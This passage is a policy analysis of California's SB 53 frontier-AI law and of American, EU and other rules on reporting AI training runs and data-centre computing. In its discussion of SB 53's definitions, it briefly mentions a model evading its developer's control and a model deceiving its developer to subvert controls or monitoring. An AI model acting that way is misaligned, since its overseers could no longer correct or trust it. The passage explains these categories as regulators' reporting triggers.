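Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

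One of these objections implies that the bill covered too few models, while the other implies that it asked too much of those it did cover. The objection about settings is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A hospital can judge the risk of using a chatbot for diagnosis, but the developer is better able to find out whether the underlying model can help someone make a weapon.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. But he wanted the rules to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving. That month he asked three academics to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

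### The California Report's case for disclosure

The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025, after receiving more than 60 responses to a draft. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. Under the approach they called "trust but verify", policy should begin with developers' own accounts, because developers know their technology best, and then give outsiders ways to check those accounts.

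They supported this with the history of other industries. Oil and tobacco companies had research on their products' harms but misrepresented important data while governments were deciding what to do. Bommasani and colleagues did not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They argued that independent assessment would have given policymakers better evidence in time to use it. The United States first required seat belts in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and they argued that AI leaves less time than earlier technologies did.

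Disclosure also suits a government that is unsure how serious the danger is. Experts disagreed over whether AI would make large-scale harm possible within months or only after decades. Evidence from disclosure is useful in either case. Requiring it need not cost much, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

Bommasani and colleagues admitted that publishing information does not by itself repair harm or guarantee that anyone is held accountable. Developers also miss some problems, so the report favoured testing by independent testers, who are more numerous and varied than any company's staff. Many companies' terms of service prohibit such research, and testers who break them risk losing access or being sued. The report supported a legal "safe harbour" for these testers, similar to the protection some security researchers have.

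It also identified a weakness in existing whistleblower laws, many of which protect only employees who report a breach of the law. A company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.

The report recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. A system that defines incidents by the harm done, without listing every possible cause, can alert a regulator to dangers that nobody predicted. The requirement would burden developers only when something went wrong, but the state would need staff to read and investigate the reports. The report cited an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency's own mandatory reporting system would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though it said the benefits would probably be far greater.

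### Whom SB 53 covers

The state senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. In his signing statement, he called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

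A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" also had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The main duties differ between the two groups:

| | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of risk assessments in that report | No | Yes |
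| Frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Critical safety incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on retaliation against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to large ones. The law also does not require any developer to tell the state that it has passed 10^26 operations, whereas the EU requires notification at its own threshold. California therefore has to rely on each company to recognise that the law covers it.

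Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
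- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The condition about oversight excludes a cyberattack that a criminal directs with a model's help at each step, because the model is not acting without human oversight. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

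### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents and its management of risks from models it uses internally. It must review the framework at least once a year.

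The security section must explain how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". Internal parties include employees, so a framework that dealt only with outside hackers would be incomplete. "Unreleased" most naturally means that the company has not published the weights, even if customers already use the model online. Otherwise the duty would end when a product went on sale, although its weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

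SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. It does not specify which attackers a company must be able to stop, whereas signatories of the EU code have to plan for capable criminal groups and insiders. A company could therefore satisfy this clause by accurately describing weak defences.

The law requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own published framework. This addresses the problem with whistleblower laws that Bommasani and colleagues described, because an employee who reports a breach of the framework is now reporting a breach of the law. The requirement also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since "we review access regularly" is harder to violate than "we review access every 30 days". A company can also weaken a promise without state approval, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

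### Transparency reports and summaries of internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the release date, intended uses, supported languages, types of output, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can include all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

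SB 53 does not require outside evaluation, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. It also lacks the annual audits that SB 1047 would have required and the safe harbour for testers that Bommasani and colleagues supported. The law therefore follows their advice on disclosure much more than their advice on verification.

A company can use a model internally for months without deploying it, which the law defines as making it available to others. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies to OES in writing. A developer could propose a summary every six months, but the law does not specify who decides whether that is reasonable. OES must restrict access to the summaries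 to officials with a specific need to know.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Summaries of SB 53 disagree about which incidents developers have to report, so the wording matters. AGORA's copy of the statute lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if it "results in death or bodily injury".
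2. Any "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Any "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. The use, by a frontier model, of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

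Items 1 and 3 make stolen weights and loss of control reportable only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk can be property damage alone. Deception of the developer is the only item that requires no harm, but the developer has to conclude that the incident demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could dispute that about almost any single event.

The confusion probably comes from a second definition in the same act. The whistleblower chapter, in California's Labor Code, also has four kinds of incident, but there the theft of weights counts if it results in death, injury "or damage to, or loss of, property". This definition helps determine which employees have protection, not what a company must report to OES.

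Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the company finds out on 1 June and nobody is hurt. Under the EU code, a signatory would have to report the theft by 6 June. SB 1047 would have required a report by 4 June if the theft had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 would require no report, which is a serious gap in a law that makes companies explain how they protect their weights.

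### Deadlines, secrecy and a federal substitute

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to OES gives the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, but OES only has to review the reports from developers.

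SB 53 exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and summaries of risk from internal use of models from California's public-records law, which normally lets people request government documents. OES and the Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The public will learn about incidents mainly from an anonymised annual summary, which OES must begin to produce in 2027.

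Developers can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General an express right to see the unredacted protocol. SB 53 does not, so the Attorney General would presumably need an investigation or a lawsuit to obtain the full text.

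Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, also lets OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for state incident reporting. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, but it does not have to require any report to the state.

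A developer that wants to follow the designated federal standard instead of California's incident rules declares this to OES. Meeting the federal standard then counts as complying with the state rules, and failing to meet it violates state law. Because the designated text can be a guidance document, California could enforce a standard that the federal government treats as voluntary. OES must withdraw the designation if the federal text no longer qualifies.

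The substitute covers only section 22757.13. The requirements for the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries of risk from internal use would still apply because they are in section 22757.12. However, OES might no longer hear about some incidents directly, which would make its annual summary less complete.

### Whistleblowers, false statements and penalties

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that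 it would have taken the same action anyway.

Large developers must also give employees an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the disclosures every quarter with directors and officers, except those the employee has accused.

The disclosure law's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes many safety and security staff, but not an accountant who notices that the company has stopped paying for a promised safeguard. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would have protected contractors, and even unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

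A frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas EU fines can reach 3%. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a company that ignored part of its framework for six months might have committed one or many. Reputational damage from a public lawsuit probably deters the largest developers more than the penalty does.

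### Compute tests and company tests

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations even though Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models. It dropped the $100 million training-cost criterion and added one based on company revenue. Lawmakers have since argued about whether such laws should cover companies based on the models they train or on their size.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended choosing a threshold that matches the purpose of the rule, then asking how early a company can know whether the rule applies, how easy the quantity behind the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because an earlier New York AI law let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and hardly any complied.

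A company knows its previous year's revenue before it starts training, accountants agree on how to measure it, and listed companies publish it. A revenue threshold also protects start-ups from paperwork. Compute is known just as early, but outsiders find it harder to verify, and its meaning changes as training methods improve.

The main objection to company tests is that a company's size is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model, and noted that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were small by measures such as number of employees. A size test can also catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advised against generic company tests, and also against using compute alone.

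SB 53 applies both a compute test and a revenue test, so it avoids covering companies that only experiment with AI. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. But the law does not cover developers that build dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, and it imposes few duties on a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet. The revenue test also lags behind growth. A developer whose revenue rises from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 will not become "large" until January 2028.

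A spending test, like the one in SB 1047, would include the laboratory without revenue. Its weakness is that prices change. With H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, as in the earlier examples, a model at the compute threshold needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

Training this model costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is above SB 1047's limit, but about $97 million at $1.40, which is below it. The same model would have fallen outside the law only because computing had become cheaper.

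The legislature recognised some of these limits, stating in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and might then require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, using criteria close to those of Bommasani and colleagues, but it can only recommend changes.

### The First Amendment objection

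The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A company could argue that SB 53 forces it to publish opinions about its own products. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the result of such a case can depend on which of three standards the court applies:

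- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely wins.
- ***Central Hudson* review** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review** applies to compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The disclosure must reasonably relate to a substantial interest without being unduly burdensome, and most laws survive.

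Companies can cite several recent decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. One of them, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), concerned a state law that required social media platforms to report how they define and deal with hate speech, extremism and disinformation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the law was probably unconstitutional. The think tank AEI quotes the court's objection that a platform had to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State".

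In a case closer to SB 53, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children and how they reduced those risks. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the court reasoned that the law made businesses give opinions about harmful content, and that such opinions were not commercial speech. The court has also rejected mandatory cancer warnings for the chemicals glyphosate and acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the danger.

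Some decisions favor the state. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's requirement that phone shops warn customers about exposure to radio-frequency radiation, although the danger was in dispute. Other courts have used the lenient standard to uphold cigarette warnings and labels showing where meat comes from. Even in *X Corp.*, the judges suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies.

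### The first ruling on an AI disclosure law

The closest ruling so far concerns a different California law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, claiming that it violated the company's free speech and unconstitutionally deprived it of its trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

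In March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal in California refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he considered the summaries commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and he thought it implausible that no customer could use them. But he applied the *Central Hudson* standard instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* standard, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning, though not a likelihood. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

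xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In a Supreme Court brief filed the same month in another case, xAI (2026) argued that compelled speech should typically face strict scrutiny. On the other side, Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) compares AB 2013's summaries to ingredient labels, and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* asks for substantial leeway for laws that give people accurate information about products. Supporters of the state were still filing briefs in July 2026, among them Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

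### How California would probably defend SB 53

The state would probably argue much as it did in its *X Corp.* brief. There the California Attorney General (2024) argued that the disclosures were uncontroversial and met the *Zauderer* standard, and that even if they did not, they would survive *Central Hudson*. The Ninth Circuit rejected that defence for social media, but Bernal's ruling suggests that it could be more successful for AI.

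The defence looks strong for the basic transparency report, because a release date or a list of supported languages is a fact about a product, much like the information in AB 2013's summaries. The state could add that preventing mass casualties is at least a substantial interest, that companies write their frameworks in their own words and choose their own thresholds, and that redaction limits the burden. The legislature also found that major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. This makes the duty more like a requirement to disclose existing policies, which the *X Corp.* judges seemed willing to accept.

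The framework and the risk summaries are more vulnerable. They require a company to assess dangers that the state has defined, much like the children's safety reports the Ninth Circuit rejected. A challenger could quote the California Report on the wide disagreement among experts about these dangers. Their link to a sale is also weaker, because a customer choosing a chatbot may have little interest in how its developer uses other models internally. The Ninth Circuit has been considering similar questions about California's climate disclosure laws, and Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights* reports that the judges focused on whether those laws compel commercial speech.

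The duty to report incidents should be easier to defend in court than the framework duty, since the reports mostly record events and go to an agency in confidence. SB 53 also has a severability clause, so if a court struck down the framework duty, the rules on incidents and whistleblowers could remain in force.

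## Duties on computing clusters and data centres, 2024 to 2026

SB 53 applies to companies that train models. SB 1047 and several federal proposals of the same period would also have applied to companies that own the chips. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the company that rents them out knows who is paying, even if the developer has told the government nothing.

Most of these proposals failed. The strongest American rule for data centres that took effect by December 2026 is an export control, which covers who uses the chips much more than what they compute. European operators must report cyber incidents and energy use, but those reports would seldom reveal a training run.

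### The plan to identify foreign cloud customers

On 29 January 2024, three days after sending its survey to AI developers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed rules for "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out processing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (BIS, 2024) explains that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. Foreign resellers of American cloud services may not know who their customers are. An executive order of January 2021 had called for identity checks to deal with this, and President Biden's order of October 2023 also called for reports on AI training.

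Under the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a provider had to find out before opening an account whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner was anyone who had substantial control of the customer or owned at least 25% of it. For foreign customers, the provider had to record names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses they connected from. It had to keep these records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

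The duty to report training depended on the customer's nationality and the model. If a foreign customer's deal could result in a large model able to assist cyberattacks, the provider had 15 days to report it to the Commerce Department. The proposal set no compute threshold for such models and left the technical conditions to later rules. The report had to give:

- the customer's identity and ultimate owner
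- the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates
- the type of AI chip and other information on training practices
- security policies for the trained weights, and any theft of weights or similar event in the previous four years

A provider would have had to ask its customer for much of this, since companies that rent out chips do not normally know how their customers store model weights. The duty applied only when the provider had "knowledge" of the deal. Export rules define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a provider could not simply avoid asking. But a customer renting 20,000 chips for "scientific computing" might still have gone unreported.

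AGORA's copy includes examples of less obvious cases. A company that invested in a foreign developer by giving it computing credits had to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use them to train such a model. If an American company trained a model for a foreign client in a building it did not own, the company had to report, but the building's owner did not.

Providers with an approved anti-abuse programme could gain an exemption from the identity checks but not from the training reports. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For the $139 million training run in the earlier example, the maximum would be $278 million.

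AGORA still listed the cloud rule as a proposal in March 2025. By then Biden's order, which contained the instruction to collect training reports, had been revoked. The 2021 order on identity checks remained in effect, and a presidential notice of March 2026 on govinfo still cites it. The department could therefore return to identity checks more easily than to training reports.

BIS was slow to abandon the reporting rule for developers and cluster owners. The rule was still among the agency's planned final rules in September 2025, nearly eight months after the revocation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

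### SB 1047's customer checks

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which was vetoed, would have covered operators of clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, the same figure as in the federal order. Operators would have had duties whenever a customer, American or foreign, used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill.

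The operator had to record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It had to repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale. It also had to be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly, which the federal cloud proposal did not require of providers.

Operators did not have to send any of this to the state. They had to keep records for seven years and hand them over if the Attorney General asked, so California would have had to suspect a training run before it could learn about one. Fines started at $50,000, rose to $100,000 for later violations and could not exceed $10 million for a series of related violations. An operator earning $139 million from one customer might have treated the lower fines as a business expense.

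The bill dealt fairly well with customers who split a run among several operators. Because it also covered large models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, an operator would have needed to start checking at about that level. To keep each share below that level, a customer would have had to split a run of 10^26 operations among four large operators. Renting from a smaller operator would have been easier, since a cluster with half the bill's capacity threshold could still complete such a run in about two months.

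SB 53 dropped the duties on operators, and with them a way to check whether developers had crossed the compute threshold.

### Security conditions in the export rule of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried another approach with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for some countries. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries and adds that BIS wanted to stop China from using chips in data centres outside China.

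The licence requirement applied to chip exports, whatever the buyer planned to compute with the chips. A data-centre operator could avoid repeated licence applications by becoming a "validated end user". BIS created this status for data centres in October 2024 and promised to review applicants against "detailed and verifiable criteria" (Federal Register, 2024). The January 2025 rule revised the programme and added security requirements for storing advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

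This gave operators a commercial reason to disclose their security, because an approved site could get chips faster. Operators whose sites were already full of chips had less reason to apply. An application could show BIS where chips were and how the operator guarded them, but it could not replace notice of a particular training run.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for some of the detailed conditions. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, BIS said it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

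BIS published a separate rule a day after the AI Diffusion Rule, and this second rule remained in effect. It requires chip manufacturers and packaging companies to vet certain customers and report on them, which helps BIS trace chips before they reach a data centre.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Export controls had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies. But BIS had advised that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology, so the controls did not cover renting the same chips in a third country. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) warned that, once the AI Diffusion Rule was gone, no American export control would restrict cloud computing.

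BIS changed its position in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, before public comment. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier amid a scandal involving the customer Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response.

The new control covers data centres anywhere in the world that receive advanced chips subject to American export rules. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed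 with the precision of its arithmetic.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 chips. This is less than a hundredth of the 100,000 chips needed to reach the cluster threshold in the 2023 order. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations on 750 chips would take:

10^26 ÷ (750 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than ten years

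The rule can therefore apply to customers with far too little computing power to train a frontier model in any useful time. Sites that share computing resources or workloads count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by placing 500 chips in each of two linked data centres. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their direct and indirect owners. If the operator will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. Operators, including foreign ones that BIS would struggle to inspect, must therefore check who owns their customers in order to buy more chips.

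After chips are delivered, an operator still needs authorisation to begin providing restricted access on them. Operators that were already doing so on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that do not obtain one risk losing access to future exports. BIS decides applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for customers with American headquarters or an American parent, if the supplier reports the transaction. These reports could help BIS map American clusters in the five countries. The remote-access control produces little information about American, European or Japanese developers elsewhere, because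 their training does not require a licence under it.

Finally, the rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the new rule also removed the validated status for data centres and the control on exporting the weights of advanced models. BIS gained a tool against one group of customers but lost its only programme that offered data centres easier access to chips in return for a security review.

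Its legal basis may not hold up in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to control such services. An operator could cite that support and the earlier advice. The government can answer that it is regulating the use of exported chips, which it already controls, and that computing capacity is only how the restricted customer benefits from them. This answer seems stronger for new shipments, which the supplier can refuse, than for chips that a foreign company bought years ago.

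### Cybersecurity and energy rules for all data centres

Other laws apply to data centres because hospitals, banks and public services depend on them. They were not written to find AI training.

| Law | Operators covered | What they report, and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive (2022/2555) | Cloud and data-centre companies, generally medium-sized or larger | Significant incidents: a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that notice |
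| EU energy efficiency directive (2023/1791) | Data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts | Energy, water and heat figures, each year by 15 May |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025 | Data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner | Significant incidents: a first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72 hours |
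| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 | Companies in critical sectors, as defined by a final rule | Substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours |

Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it seriously disrupts the operator's service, costs the operator a lot of money or does considerable damage to others. Under detailed rules from 2024, any complete outage of a cloud service longer than 30 minutes also counts as significant. An operator might therefore have to report a power failure that interrupted a training run, or an intruder who copied a customer's model weights, but would not have to report a training run that passed without incident.

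A national cybersecurity authority could hear of stolen weights within 24 hours, while the AI Office might wait five days for a signatory's first report under the code of practice. NIS2's definition of a data-centre service, however, excludes data centres that a company owns and uses only for its own purposes. A developer that trains on its own chips in its own data centre may therefore have no duty as a data-centre operator, although it could still have one as a cloud provider. The British bill covers such data centres above 10 megawatts. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including servers, networking and cooling, so a 10-megawatt site could run about 7,000 of them.

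The energy reports cover normal operation as well as accidents, and the 500-kilowatt threshold includes sites with only a few hundred such chips. The reports show how large a site is but do not identify its chips or customers, and their yearly electricity totals do not separate training a model from answering users' questions. The public sees only combined figures for each country and the EU, so outsiders cannot pick out a single cluster.

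CIRCIA's duties depend on a final rule from the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency published a draft in April 2024, then in 2025 moved its target for the final rule to May 2026. Like NIS2, the draft would require reports of incidents, so a training run without an incident would not have to be reported.

Malaysia has proposed something closer to a register of clusters. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A government could learn much more about AI capacity from these disclosures than from the EU's energy figures, because import records would identify the hardware and power use would suggest whether it was running.

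### What outsiders can estimate

Outsiders can notice a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town even if no law requires its owner to disclose it. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of large AI sites from satellite images, building permits and companies' own statements. Cooling equipment is visible from above and gives an idea of how much heat the chips produce, and therefore how much power they use.

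Such estimates are more accurate for power than for computing capacity. A site of 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 H100 chips, right at the old federal threshold. Nvidia's later B200 performs somewhat more than twice as many operations per second for roughly 1.4 times the power, so the same site filled with B200s would have about 60% more capacity. An analyst who measured the power perfectly could still be wrong by that much if they didn't know which chips were installed. Half-empty halls add to the error, because satellite images can show a finished building before its chips arrive.

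Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem. Epoch estimated that the data in its 2025 study of AI supercomputers covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The giant American sites that companies publicise are easier for researchers to find than Chinese sites or clusters inside ordinary data centres. Researchers also cannot see who has rented a cluster, which is the information a regulator would most want from its operator.

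### Whether operators should report

The best argument for requiring operators to report is that there are few of them. Belfield expected that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, because frontier training needs huge, expensive sites and chips from very few suppliers. He thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be possible by 2030, in a data centre using 5 gigawatts. A data centre that size would use as much power as a city of a million people and would be impossible to hide.

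The runs that current laws cover are much easier to overlook. About 16,000 H100 chips can perform 10^26 operations in six months using only about 22 megawatts, an ordinary load for a data centre. Satellite images would not reveal that someone was training a frontier model there. This weakens the claim that large runs are hard to hide, but it strengthens the case for asking operators, because their invoices would show a customer renting 16,000 chips for half a year.

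Cloud companies' customers have good reasons to object to usage reports. Rivals could learn something from a leaked report that a drug company had rented 30,000 chips from March to June, and a file on every large customer would attract spies. Belfield suggests giving auditors anonymised usage reports, backed by a technical check. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to random chips, and a chip that does not respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation and cannot tell from a late response alone whether the chip was training a model or serving a chatbot, so somebody would still have to ask the customer.

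Training spread over several sites is harder to regulate, and Belfield wrote that advances in it would weaken his proposals. Counting all the computing power one customer rents, as the November 2026 rule does for linked data centres, works better than setting a threshold for each cluster. If the customer rents from unrelated companies, only an agency that receives all their reports can add up the total. SB 1047 would have left those records with the operators, where nobody could have combined them.

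Companies that commented on the 2021 order warned that foreign customers might leave American cloud providers if the government could restrict their accounts. BIS acknowledged this risk in its 2024 proposal, which required the Commerce Secretary to consider any significant competitive disadvantage before imposing such a restriction. Requiring only identity checks and training reports would give honest customers less reason to leave, though customers that wanted secrecy could still choose a foreign provider.

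The remote-access rule is less exposed to this problem because it applies to American-controlled chips in any country. A customer can avoid it only by finding an operator that breaks the rule or uses other chips, such as Huawei's Ascend. The same method could support a duty to report large training runs by customers of any nationality, but BIS has used it only to control access by companies from China and the other restricted countries.

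## South Korea and China, 2023 to 2026

Several governments with important AI industries impose no binding duties for frontier models. Japan and the United Kingdom, for example, rely mainly on cooperation. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes Japan's 2025 law as fostering AI through government guidance instead of regulation and penalties. The United Kingdom has no frontier-model statute, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

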